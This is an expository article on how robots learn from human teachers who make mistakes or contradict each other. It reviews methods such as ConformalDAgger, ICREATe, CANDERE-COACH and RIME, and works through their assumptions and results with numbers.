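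In a simulated task, a teacher wanted a cup in one place, then switched to another midway through training. With ConformalDAgger, the share of time steps at which the teacher intervened rose immediately from about 20 to about 60 percent. With EnsembleDAgger, which relies on disagreement between networks, it stayed close to 30 percent. When the teacher's preference didn't change, the two methods performed similarly.

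Zhao and colleagues also tested a real arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard. After 50 demonstrations with straight strokes, the teacher switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger again requested more help, and the retrained policy made a more distinct zigzag than the policies trained with two of the three other methods. The ensemble consisted of three samples from a single diffusion policy, whose spread is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of separately trained policies might have done better, though it would still have lacked any information about the change.

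The error rate is guaranteed only in the long run, and Zhao and colleagues point out that robots don't usually operate that way. Each simulated episode lasted at most 100 steps and started with the range reset to its initial width.

ConformalDAgger also treats everything the teacher does as correct. A wide range shows that the teacher and the policy disagree, but the robot learns from the teacher's new actions whether the teacher has a better idea or is getting tired. It discards its oldest data once it has 300 recordings in the simulation or 6,000 on the real arm, so a teacher who becomes careless can gradually replace their own good demonstrations with bad ones.

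### When the first teacher sets the standard

The compatibility score has the opposite bias. It treats the base operator's style as correct, which Gandhi and colleagues call their biggest assumption, so a newcomer with a better method will get red lights and rejections. Their example is a robot that learns to pour cereal into the bowl before the milk and then guides every later teacher to do the same.

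The food-plating study may contain a mild case of this. The base operator's demonstrations took 307 time steps on average, and the unguided newcomers' took 264. With guidance, the newcomers slowed to 278. Faster isn't necessarily better, and adding the unguided demonstrations made the policy worse, but this shows only that the two styles mixed badly. Gandhi and colleagues didn't train a policy on the newcomers' demonstrations alone, which would have shown whether sideways tilting was a good method.

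The problem is worse when the base policy is poor, because the score compares a newcomer's action with the policy's prediction instead of the base operator's actions. On Round Nut, the base policy failed 87 percent of the time. If its five networks all predict nearly the same wrong action, the score will penalise anyone who demonstrates the right one.

Gandhi and colleagues reply that they designed the method for tasks where the choice of style, such as which way to approach a nut, doesn't matter. This is reasonable, because a small dataset in one consistent style is often better than a larger mixed one. They add that people with strong preferences can at least see that they are deviating and decide whether to give enough demonstrations to establish their own style. But the software would have to let them override the rejections, a feature Gandhi and colleagues leave to future work.

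Another option is to choose the standard deliberately. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) scores each recorded action by how much it helps a policy reproduce a small set of validation demonstrations that represent the desired behaviour. Whoever picks these demonstrations sets the standard, rather than the first teacher. The score uses the action's largest effect on any one validation example, so an action that matters in only one situation can still score well. Reported success rates were up to 23.2 percent higher in simulation and 30.0 percent higher on a real robot than with methods that compare states and actions.

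Live guidance can also help without steering people towards anyone's style. *EgoGuide* (2026) guides where people start their demonstrations, and raised success on a pepper-sorting task from 10 to 50 percent with the same number of demonstrations. *FeasibleCap* (2026) gives feedback on whether the robot could carry out the movement. It cites an earlier system that showed people a virtual robot, which raised the share of demonstrations a real robot could replay from 1.3 to 71.1 percent. However, these checks would not stop two good styles from clashing.

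The most direct answer to the objection is to judge demonstrations by how they affect the robot's performance. *CUPID* (2025) estimates how each demonstration affects the results of a trained policy when it controls the robot, and reports that intuitive measures of quality sometimes selected worse data than random choice. The same approach can select new demonstrations as well as filter old ones, but *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* warns that its scores can be noisy when the robot has made only a few attempts. Asking an expert to choose between the old style and the new one is not a reliable substitute. Chen and colleagues point out that even experts struggle to tell which demonstrations will work for the robot, because successful ones can differ in many small ways.

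Setting aside a demonstration with a low compatibility score would therefore be better than deleting it. If the same person's demonstrations keep scoring low, someone could train a second policy on them and compare its success rate with the first policy's. Reliably telling a policy that succeeds 60 percent of the time from one that succeeds 85 percent takes about 50 trials of each. That much testing is practical for a new way of plating food that several people prefer, but not for every rejected demonstration.

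## Asking the teacher again where feedback is contradictory

When two training inputs conflict, another option is to ask the teacher again. Celemin and Kober's method, ICREATe (Interactive Corrections and Reinforcements for an Epistemic and Aleatoric uncertainty-aware Teaching), alerts the teacher when the robot reaches a state where earlier feedback was contradictory or where there has been no feedback yet. ICREATe never deletes inputs, so new answers have to outweigh any wrong ones in the training data.

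### One policy from corrections and ratings

The teacher watches the robot and can correct it by taking over, as in HG-DAgger, or rate what it has just done with a reward or punishment, as in TAMER. The software stores each input as a state $s$, an action $a$ and a value $h$, with 1 for approval and −1 for punishment. A correction counts as approval of the teacher's own action. A rating applies to the robot's action one time step earlier, because the teacher has to see an action's effect before rating it.

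The robot chooses from a list of actions, and each input gives every action on the list a target $l_i$. If $h = 1$, the target is 1 for action $a$ and 0 for the others. If $h = -1$, it is 0 for the punished action and 1 for all the others. The policy then learns by minimising

$$-\sum_i l_i \ln \pi(a_i \mid s)$$

With enough training, the action probabilities at a state become proportional to the sums of the targets. Suppose the actions are left, straight and right, and the teacher punishes straight twice and right once. The sums are 3, 1 and 2, so left becomes the most likely action, although the teacher never demonstrated or rewarded it. If the teacher instead demonstrates left once and later punishes it, every action has a sum of 1, and the policy gives all three the same probability.

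### A network that predicts the policy's mistakes

The network splits into several branches after its first hidden layer. Most of them form an ensemble, whose average gives the policy and whose disagreement gives the epistemic uncertainty. A separate branch, $A(s)$, estimates how likely the policy is to go against a training input at state $s$. After each policy update, it trains on targets that compare the policy's preferred action $\pi(s)$ with the recorded feedback:

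$$m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h=1 \text{ and } a\neq\pi(s)\\ 1 & \text{if } h=-1 \text{ and } a=\pi(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$A(s)$ should therefore approach the share of a state's inputs that the policy contradicts. In Case A, with five left turns and five right turns, the policy can match only half of them whichever way it turns, so $A(s)$ is 0.5. In Case B, with nine left turns and one slip, it is 0.1, and in Case C, where the teacher always drives into the obstacle, it is 0. A threshold of 0.3 would trigger a query only in Case A. Missing the slip in Case B does little harm because this policy picks the most probable action instead of an average, so it still turns left.

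Celemin and Kober interpret the policy's failures as contradictions because they assume the network can reproduce any consistent set of inputs after enough training. Early on, the network hasn't had enough training, so the robot also asks about states it hasn't learned yet. They consider this a good side effect, since more feedback helps in those states too.

The assumption can also fail in the other direction. The targets come from the same data that trained the policy, so a large network may already have learned to reproduce a teacher's mistake, as a mean-variance network can. $A(s)$ would then be close to 0, and the robot would not ask the teacher again.

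If either uncertainty exceeds its threshold, the software alerts the teacher while the robot keeps acting. The teacher can respond with a correction or a rating, or do nothing.

### Counting silence as approval

Doing nothing has consequences, because of a rule that Celemin and Kober call passive rewarding. If the robot has been asking continuously for longer than a grace period $t_g$ and the teacher hasn't intervened, the software records approval of whatever the robot is doing. It continues to do so at every time step until the teacher intervenes or the query ends. The grace period is long enough for 95 percent of human reactions:

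$$\int_0^{t_g} P(x)\,dx = 0.95$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of reaction times. In an example from Knox and Stone's work on TAMER, $t_g$ is about 1.3 seconds. The teacher can turn off passive rewarding by signalling that they are busy or don't know whether the robot is right.

This rule is useful when the conflicting actions are all correct. In Case A, a teacher who keeps alternating between left and right would leave $A(s)$ at 0.5, and the robot would never stop asking. If the robot turns left and the teacher silently approves ten times, the count changes from five against five to fifteen against five, $A(s)$ falls to 0.25, and the queries stop.

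### Simulated teachers who are wrong 40 percent of the time

Celemin and Kober first used a simulated teacher, because nobody can measure how often a real one is wrong in these tasks. The simulated teacher was an expert policy that gave wrong feedback in 40 percent of its interventions. To give a wrong correction, it chose at random from the wrong actions, and to give a wrong rating, it reversed the right one. With "mixed" feedback, half the interventions were corrections and half were ratings.

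In some runs, the teacher made no mistakes at time steps when it was asked about a contradiction, on the assumption that an alert makes people concentrate. The table gives the returns in CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright and the maximum return is 200.

| Method | Feedback | Usual errors | Error-free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | corrections | 107.6 | – |
| ICREATe without passive rewarding | corrections | 129.3 | 198.2 |
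| ICREATe without passive rewarding | mixed | 122.9 | 193.9 |
| ICREATe | corrections | 188.7 | 196.5 |
| ICREATe | mixed | 193.0 | 199.5 |

In the table's biggest contrast, 199.5 against 107.6, ICREATe had a more reliable teacher than HG-DAgger. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) avoids this problem in its own tests by using a scripted answerer that is right only 80 percent of the time. It argues that a perfect answerer "would build the pro-dialogue conclusion into the apparatus".

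The fairest comparison uses only corrections and the usual errors. The HG-DAgger version in this test already asked about unfamiliar states, so the first two rows differ only in the added queries about contradictions. These queries raise the return from 107.6 to 129.3, and passive rewarding then raises it to 188.7. With error-free answers, the return reaches 198.2 without passive rewarding, which leaves almost nothing to gain. Most of the improvement in CartPole therefore comes from either perfect answers or passive rewarding, and the queries contribute much less.

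The other tests used three Atari games. The robot, here a program, learned Skiing and Pong from the console's memory and Enduro, a racing game, from screen images. All results in this table are with the usual errors, and higher is better.

| Method | Feedback | Skiing | Pong | Enduro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | corrections | −9,540 | 4.8 | 79.3 |
| ICREATe without passive rewarding | corrections | −8,609 | 12.5 | 84.9 |
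| ICREATe without passive rewarding | mixed | −10,355 | 5.5 | 46.8 |
| ICREATe | corrections | −6,623 | 16.4 | 99.5 |
| ICREATe | mixed | −9,308 | 4.9 | 57.7 |

With corrections alone, queries about contradictions helped in every game, and passive rewarding helped further. Pong was the only game in which the queries accounted for more of the gain than passive rewarding did.

HG-DAgger did better than ICREATe with mixed feedback in Enduro, where even error-free answers brought ICREATe only to 69.1. In Skiing, HG-DAgger also beat ICREATe with mixed feedback but no passive rewarding. The comparison puts ICREATe at a disadvantage because half of its feedback consisted of ratings. CartPole has only two actions, so punishing one reveals the right one, but with nine actions a punishment still leaves eight possibilities. Celemin and Kober allowed ratings so that teachers would have more freedom,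 but in these games the ratings reduced performance.

They don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so small differences, such as 4.9 against 4.8 in Pong, mean little.

### Fourteen people and a robot arm

Fourteen people without a technical background then taught the Skiing program with a keyboard. Each spent ten minutes with each of five versions, in random order, and could give both corrections and ratings. A smiley appeared in a window beside the game whenever the program requested feedback. The table gives averages. Usefulness is on a scale from −2 to 2, and mental demand is on a scale from 0 to 100.

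| Version | Game score | Inputs given | Usefulness | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No queries | −15,387 | 14,473 | 0.64 | 68 |
| Queries about unfamiliar states | −10,872 | 13,196 | 1.19 | 59 |
| Queries about contradictions | −8,554 | 12,049 | 1.47 | 45 |
| Both kinds of query | −7,752 | 10,432 | 1.50 | 43 |
| Both, with passive rewarding | −7,034 | 9,240 | 1.51 | 41 |

People who received queries gave less feedback and trained better policies. They were most satisfied with queries about contradictions alone (1.05 on the same scale as usefulness, compared with 0.77 for both kinds together), perhaps because extra alerts are irritating.

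These results are encouraging, but Celemin and Kober report no significance tests. They also don't report how many alerts each version produced or include a version with randomly timed alerts. A smiley shown at any time might have kept people's attention on the game, so the study can't show that asking about contradictions in particular helped.

On a KUKA robot arm, an expert taught four tasks with a gamepad: pushing a box into place, intercepting a moving object, and stopping a swinging ball in one and in two dimensions. The interception task took about 20 minutes to learn. These tests show that the method works on a physical robot at a practical speed. They don't compare it with another method, and using an expert teacher only weakly tests how it handles mistakes.

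### Whether a second answer helps

Celemin and Kober argue that queries help even if the teacher makes as many mistakes when answering them. If 40 percent of the feedback is wrong, 40 percent of the states may contain contradictory feedback. The robot asks again in those states, and 60 percent of the new answers are right. These answers shift the feedback towards the right action in 24 percent of all states (60 percent of 40 percent). That leaves 16 percent where the feedback favours a wrong action, compared with 40 percent without queries.

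In a task with two actions, asking the teacher again only where feedback is contradictory misses some errors, because a wrong answer creates a contradiction only if the same state also has a right one. Suppose the teacher has answered twice in every state, and each answer independently has a 60 percent chance of being right. Both answers are right in 36 percent of states, both are wrong in 16 percent, and they conflict in 48 percent. A third answer settles 28.8 percent of all states correctly and 19.2 percent wrongly. Together with the 16 percent that the robot doesn't ask about again, 35.2 percent of states are still wrong. Reducing this to about 15 percent by majority vote would take 25 answers per state, although a network could need fewer because it can pool answers from neighbouring states.

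The original figure is more realistic for games with more actions. With nine actions, two random wrong answers match only one time in eight, so the teacher gives the same wrong answer twice in 2 percent of states. Nearly all mistakes then show up as contradictions.

Both calculations hold only if the teacher's errors are independent. The simulated teacher's errors are, because the software draws each one at random, but real errors often aren't. Without queries, participants in the user study gave an average of 14,473 inputs in ten minutes, or 24 per second. Nobody can press keys that fast, so the software must have counted an input at every time step while someone held a key down. A lapse of half a second would then produce the same wrong input about twelve times in nearly identical states.

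Errors also tend to be more common in difficult states, where contradictions accumulate. Suppose the teacher is wrong 10 percent of the time in half the states and 70 percent of the time in the other half, which still averages 40 percent. After two answers per state, 70 percent of the contradictory states are difficult ones. A third answer in a contradictory state is then right only 48 percent of the time, slightly less often than a random choice between two actions.

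A query can also affect the teacher's error rate. Celemin and Kober acknowledge that people may still get confused or change their minds after a query, and treat their two simulated settings as rough upper and lower bounds on how a real teacher would perform. The lower bound may not hold if queries cause teachers to make more errors. Hou (2025), in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, warns that frequent requests can force teachers to switch between situations, which increases their mental load and introduces errors. Hou therefore requests demonstrations in order of increasing difficulty.

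Teachers sometimes contradict themselves without making a mistake. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* describes a model in which people's ratings depend on how good the policy already is. A teacher might reward a clumsy turn in the first minute and punish the same turn in the tenth. The newer rating is then the better guide, but ICREATe gives both the same weight.

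### When the teacher isn't paying attention

Passive rewarding treats the teacher's silence as positive feedback, whereas TAMER learns nothing from silence because the trainer may have stopped watching. Celemin and Kober argue that silence is more meaningful after an alert, because the alert makes the teacher attentive. They also cite earlier experiments in support of their rule.

Silence is weaker evidence that the robot's action is right when the teacher is distracted more often. Suppose the action is right half the time, and an attentive teacher objects to every wrong action and to no right ones. If the teacher misses 20 percent of the queries, the action is right in 83 percent of the cases where the teacher is silent. If the teacher misses half, the figure is 67 percent. Both figures are higher than the 60 percent accuracy of the simulated teacher's explicit answers, so silence can be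 useful evidence even from a fairly inattentive person.

It is less clear why passive rewarding worked so well in the simulations. Celemin and Kober fix the simulated teacher's overall rate of feedback but don't explain what determines which queries it leaves unanswered. If the teacher's silence didn't depend on whether the robot's action was right, the software was only adding the robot's own choices to the training data. That can stabilise a policy that is already right in most states, but it adds no information about the states where the policy is wrong.

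A distracted teacher can quickly do a lot of damage to the robot's learning. If the robot takes ten actions per second and the teacher looks away for five seconds during a continuous query, the software records 37 approvals. These make the policy more confident and lower both uncertainties, so the robot may stop asking for feedback just as the teacher looks back. The signal for turning off passive rewarding doesn't help, because a teacher who hasn't noticed a query won't think to use it.

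Cameras could help a little by capturing the teacher's reactions. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016) found that people smiled and nodded when a robot they were teaching got something right, and frowned or looked away when it made a mistake. But some people showed much less than others, and some reactions didn't match what the robot had done. Looking away could also mean either disapproval or boredom.

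A more reliable solution is to wait for an explicit answer. In *ASkDAgger*, Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025) have the uncertain robot show the teacher what it plans to do. The teacher can approve the plan, say which other goal it would achieve, or demonstrate something better. The plan counts as approved only if the teacher explicitly approves it. Answering many times per second would exhaust the teacher, so the method is for larger decisions, such as where to grasp an object. However, Luijkx and colleagues assume high-quality expert data, so the method doesn't deal with contradictory teaching.

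### More specific questions

A smiley doesn't show the teacher what the contradiction is, or even that there is one. In recent methods, the robot asks about something specific. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who demonstrates how to carry a cup and keeps it upright every time, but carries it past a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on the cup.

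The ASQ method measures how much each feature of the task, such as the distance to the laptop, varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations that did or didn't take the feature into account. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations with that feature in mind. It learns from both sets, relying on the new demonstrations mainly for the named feature and on the old ones for the rest.

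Twelve people tested the questions on a real Franka arm. When the robot named the feature, its learned objective improved on average by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible results. The objective got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. But without the special weighting, naming the feature also made the objective worse, by 0.017. With the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from knowing what the teacher was concentrating on.

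Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the participants' workload, and only five of the twelve preferred it. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether ASQ can identify that feature from real people's demonstrations.

The robot can ask the teacher to choose between two options instead of giving another demonstration. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the options differ in the feature the robot is uncertain about, and the robot explains what to look at. In simulations and a user study, both the way it chose questions and the explanations improved what it learned, especially when it could ask only a few questions. The wording also matters, because questions that are hard to answer can lead to wrong or uncertain answers, and then to more questions (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on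 Information Gain*, 2026).

Sometimes the robot can check a person's claim itself. In *Knowing When to Yield*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) study household robots in a text-only simulation, where a person may wrongly claim, for example, that a saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. Their system, GAVA, accepts the claim, rejects it, looks in the cabinet or asks the person again, depending on which has the lowest expected cost.

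The same reasoning shows when asking an unreliable teacher is worthwhile. If a wrong decision carries a loss of 1 and two options are equally likely to be right, choosing without asking gives an average loss of 0.5. An answer that is right 80 percent of the time reduces this to 0.2, so asking is worthwhile if the interruption adds a loss of less than 0.3. With a teacher who is right 60 percent of the time, the limit is 0.1. This limit is higher if the robot will use the answer many times, as it does when learning a policy.

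In the example, the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision, 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking, so the robot opens the cabinet, finds no saltshaker and rejects the claim. In a test with 340 claims, a version that also used information about the usual locations of objects judged 98.8 percent correctly and had lower penalties than a version without it. Cheng and colleagues used scripted speakers and gave the robot a complete list of what was in each place it inspected, which a real camera may not provide.

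A robot that can check a person's answer itself, for example by looking in a cabinet, can detect errors even when the person is consistently wrong. A robot learning to steer usually can't check this way, but it may be able to ask someone else. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) describes robots that choose among several teachers for each query, based on whose help has led to the most progress so far.

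## Detecting wrong ratings and labels from confidence and loss

A wrong steering command can be far from the right one, which makes it easier to detect, but a wrong rating has no error size to check. If the teacher presses the wrong button, a +1 becomes a −1, which looks exactly like an intended punishment. The same problem affects comparisons between two attempts and instruction labels such as "open the oven", which come from a short list. The only way to find these errors from the data alone is to check the probability a model assigns to each label. If the recorded label has probability $p$, the usual training loss is $-\ln p$, so confidence and loss contain the same information.

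### Ratings that are wrong half the time

Suppose a robot considers an action equally likely to be right or wrong, and the teacher's ratings are wrong with probability $\epsilon$. After one approval, the odds that the action is right are $(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon$, which is 9 to 1 if 10 percent of ratings are wrong and 3 to 2 if 40 percent are. If 50 percent are wrong, the odds stay even no matter how many ratings the teacher gives.

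The average information in one rating is 1 bit minus the entropy of the error rate. It falls quickly as the error rate rises, to only 0.03 bits at 40 percent.

In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) simulated a robot that received a rating after every action while it learned to sort objects or find its way through a maze. The table gives the number of steps within which the robot learned the task in 99 percent of 1,000 training sessions. The last column covers sessions in which the teacher also made hand signals whose meaning the robot had to work out.

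| Wrong ratings | Information per rating | Sorting | Maze | Maze with hand signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 503 | 393 | 39 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 892 | 871 | 47 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 4,065 | 5,681 | 135 |
| 50% | 0 | never | never | only 3 sessions learned it |

The hand signals help because each signal applies to every state that needs the same action, so the robot can pool its ratings from those states. Pooling makes up for many of the errors when 30 percent of the ratings are wrong, but not when 50 percent are.

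Ratings that carry no information can still harm learning. Najar and colleagues had a robot learn a maze from an automatic score for reaching the goal, and it needed at most about 25,000 steps in 99 percent of sessions. When they added ratings that were wrong half the time, the robot never learned the maze, because the algorithm treated every rating as evidence.

A teacher who is wrong 90 percent of the time is as informative as one who is wrong 10 percent of the time, if the robot knows to reverse the first teacher's ratings. As with good and bad demonstrations, a robot can't tell from the ratings alone whether most of them are right, so its learning method has to assume they are or start from a few that someone has checked.

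Labels from a longer list tolerate more random errors because, as in games with many actions, the wrong answers rarely coincide.

### Confident learning

The best-known general method for finding wrong labels comes from outside robotics. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use any classifier that outputs probabilities, and proceed as follows:

1. Split the data into parts. For each part, train the classifier on the other parts and use it to predict the labels of this one.
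2. For each label, compute a threshold, which is the average probability that the classifier gives this label to the examples that carry it.
3. For each example, find the labels whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, choose the most probable. If there are none, leave the example out of the count.
4. If the chosen label differs from the given one, mark the example as a suspected error.
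5. Scale the counts to match the number of examples with each given label. This estimates how often people confuse one label with another.
6. Remove the suspected errors and retrain, giving more weight to labels that lost many examples.

Here are eight robot recordings with the label "pick up" or "place".

| Recording | Given label | Probability of "pick up" | Probability of "place" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
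| 1 | pick up | 0.95 | 0.05 | pick up |
| 2 | pick up | 0.90 | 0.10 | pick up |
| 3 | pick up | 0.85 | 0.15 | pick up |
| 4 | pick up | 0.20 | 0.80 | place (suspected error) |
| 5 | place | 0.30 | 0.70 | place |
| 6 | place | 0.35 | 0.65 | place |
| 7 | place | 0.45 | 0.55 | not counted |
| 8 | place | 0.60 | 0.40 | not counted |

The threshold for "pick up" is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20, which is 0.725. The threshold for "place" is 0.575. Only Recording 4 reaches the threshold for a label other than its own. A simpler rule that flags every recording for which the classifier gives another label a higher probability would also flag Recording 8. But this classifier tends to give higher probabilities for "pick up", so 0.60 is relatively weak evidence for that label. After scaling, an estimated one recording in eight has the wrong label.

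Northcutt and colleagues report that confident learning did better than seven other methods on CIFAR, a standard set of small labelled photographs. In ImageNet, it estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so these labels are too general but not false. Robot instructions can overlap in the same way ("pick up the mug" and "clear the table"), which is a good reason to have a person check suspected errors before deleting them. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes using confident learning to choose candidates for human review.

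The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true label. Under this assumption, people can confuse "pick up" with "place" more often than with "open the oven", but they don't make more mistakes when, for example, an object blocks the camera. Real annotators probably violate this assumption often.

Northcutt and colleagues describe their problem as telling a model's own errors (epistemic uncertainty) from errors in the labels (aleatoric uncertainty), but confident learning doesn't estimate the two separately. It uses a single probability for each label, and the thresholds only correct for a classifier that is generally too sure or too unsure about a label. Neither shows whether recording 8 is ambiguous or unlike anything the classifier trained on. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls confident learning the state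 of the art among methods that detect errors by selecting samples, and combines this kind of detection with uncertainty estimates.

### Memorisation

Step 1 of confident learning is necessary because a network that trains on a wrong label for long enough will learn it. Large networks can fit even completely random labels. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise such labels.

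In one experiment, a network was trained on 1,000 images for a single pass, starting from 100 different sets of random weights. With real labels, the network got some images right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random data, the images differed much less in difficulty. If the network had memorised images one by one, there would be no reason for the same ones to be easy every time, so it must have been using patterns.

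The order follows from how training works. Suppose 100 ratings concern nearly the same action in nearly the same state, and the teacher meant to approve every time but pressed the wrong button ten times. Each rating shifts the network's score towards itself in proportion to the prediction error. At the start, the network gives approval a probability of 0.5, so every rating has an error of 0.5. The errors total 45 for the 90 correct ratings and 5 for the ten wrong ones, so the score moves towards approval. When the probability reaches 0.9, each correct rating has an error of 0.1 and each wrong one has an error of 0.9. Both groups then total 9, and their effects cancel out.

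Unless the 100 states are identical, a flexible network can then fit the ten wrong ratings too, just as a mean-variance network can fit a slip. The table shows the loss at each stage, assuming the network eventually gives every recorded rating a probability of 0.99.

| Stage of training | Loss of a correct rating | Loss of a wrong rating |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Pattern learned | 0.11 | 2.30 |
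| Errors memorised | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A high loss is therefore a useful warning only in the middle stage of training, which in practice comes fairly early. According to *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically, learn in the same order, picking up the strongest correlations first and the noise late.

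It isn't obvious when the middle stage ends. Arpit and colleagues found that networks take much longer to fit noise when there is more of it, so a robot with 100 ratings may memorise its teacher's mistakes quite early in training. They also found that dropout can hinder memorisation without making a network worse on real data. All of this comes from image classification, though, and may not carry over to robots, whose consecutive states are far more alike than two photographs.

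### What this means for a robot that retrains after every session

Suppose a robot keeps the same network and makes ten passes through all its ratings after each teaching session. By the end of the fifth session, it has trained on the first session's ratings 50 times and on the latest ones only ten times. A mistake from the first session may now have a loss near 0, while correct ratings from the fifth may still have a high loss, especially in states the robot has only just learned to reach. Filtering all the ratings with one loss threshold would then keep the mistake and discard the correct ratings.

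One remedy is to compute and store the loss of each rating before the network trains on it. This adds little computation, but the network may have memorised earlier mistakes, in which case it will flag the teacher's corrections. A safer option is to periodically train a fresh network on all the ratings and record their losses partway through training. Confident learning's cross-validation also works, as long as each fold contains only whole sessions. With a small network and a few thousand ratings, retraining and cross-validation both take little computation.

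### Filtering and flipping ratings

Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, built a filter for robots and programs that learn only from approval and punishment. Their starting point is Deep COACH, which makes an action more probable after an approval and less probable after a punishment. They add a classifier that predicts the teacher's rating from the state and the action:

1. Train the classifier on a few ratings that are known to be correct.
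2. Take a batch of recorded ratings and sort them by the classifier's loss.
3. Keep the ratings with the smallest losses. If 30 percent of the teacher's ratings are wrong, keep 70 percent.
4. Reverse some of the ratings with the largest losses, because the opposite of a wrong binary rating is the right one.
5. Train both the policy and the classifier on the kept and reversed ratings.

The tests used three simulated tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft, and finding a key to open a door. The teacher was a program that rated each action by comparing it with an expert policy's choice, and the researchers flipped some of its ratings at random. With unlimited ratings, plain Deep COACH slowly learned to balance the pole even when 40 percent were wrong, but its performance got worse over time when the number of ratings was limited.

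With 30 percent errors, CANDERE-COACH did better than Deep COACH on all three tasks and was the only method that learned to land the spacecraft. The paper claims success with up to 40 percent errors, but at that level its final average score on the landing task was below the threshold for a successful landing.

Li and colleagues also tested retraining on the pole-balancing task, without using step 4. They gave the classifier 25 correct ratings to start with, then measured the share of ratings passing the filter that were correct. When they didn't train the classifier further, the share stayed around 70 percent, the same as with no filter, since 30 percent of all the ratings were wrong. The robot kept reaching states the classifier had not been trained on. When the classifier continued training, the share rose to about 95 percent. It avoided memorising most of the errors because it trained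 only on ratings that had passed its own filter. When 40 percent of the ratings were wrong, retraining worked less well, and the share fell and then fluctuated.

CANDERE-COACH relies on the loss alone, without estimating uncertainty, and requires someone to know the teacher's error rate. If that rate is set to 30 percent but only 10 percent of the ratings are wrong, the filter will drop or reverse at least 20 correct ones in every 100 ratings. Li and colleagues also assume that every rating is equally likely to be wrong, and they leave a test with human teachers to future work.

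### Wrong preferences

When a teacher compares two attempts, the robot usually learns a reward model, which scores each moment of an attempt. If the scores of the two attempts add up to $R_0$ and $R_1$, the model predicts that the teacher will prefer the first with probability

$$P = \frac{e^{R_0}}{e^{R_0}+e^{R_1}}$$

If the predicted rewards for two attempts total 5 and 3, the predicted probability that the teacher will choose the first is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the teacher chooses the first attempt and 2.13 if the teacher chooses the second.

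Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, derive a threshold for how large a loss should look suspicious. Suppose that every correct preference has a loss of at most $\rho$. The model then gives the right answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$ each time, so a wrong answer has a probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, and its loss is at least

$$-\ln\bigl(1-e^{-\rho}\bigr) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

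If $\rho$ is 0.1, wrong preferences have a loss of at least 2.35, and the gap between the two groups is wide. If $\rho$ is 0.69, the lower bound is also 0.69 and there is no gap. This happens whenever the teacher compares two attempts that are about equally good, because the right prediction is then close to 50 percent and either answer has a loss of about 0.69. RIME can't detect a mistake in such a comparison, but the mistake also does little damage.

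In practice, nobody knows which preferences are correct, so RIME sets $\rho$ to the largest loss among the preferences it trusted in the previous round. It also raises the threshold by a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses, and this tolerance shrinks as training goes on. RIME trains on preferences with losses below the threshold and ignores those above it, but reverses any with a loss above 6.9. A loss that high means the model gives the teacher's answer a probability of less than one in a thousand.

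The main tests used six simulated tasks and a scripted teacher, and the researchers randomly reversed 10 to 30 percent of the teacher's preferences. The table gives results for four of the tasks with 30 percent reversed. The first two columns are success rates in percent, and the last two are scores for walking. PEBBLE is the method that RIME extends. The middle row is PEBBLE with a simpler filter that drops the preferences with the largest losses, up to 30 percent of the total.

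| Method | Button Press | Hammer | Two-legged walker | Four-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 22.0 | 8.6 | 431 | 125 |
| PEBBLE, largest losses dropped | 74.1 | 37.6 | 572 | 295 |
| RIME | 80.0 | 58.5 | 741 | 301 |

On Button Press and with the four-legged walker, nearly all of the improvement comes from dropping the labels with the largest losses, which takes very little code. RIME's advantage over this simpler filter is bigger on the other two tasks, but its success rate on Hammer had a standard deviation of 42 points. The simpler filter also benefited from a 30 percent limit that matched the true error rate.

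RIME failed at 40 percent errors on one task and 45 percent on another, and still failed with ten times as many preferences. Even at 30 percent errors, it needed 80,000 preferences on the Hammer task, which would take about 67 hours at the pace of the human volunteers in the same paper (100 in about five minutes).

Those volunteers were five students with no robotics background who taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They knew only the goal, and couldn't tell whether a pair of clips came from RIME or PEBBLE. Nearly 40 percent of their answers conflicted with a reward function experts had written for the task. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 preferences and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

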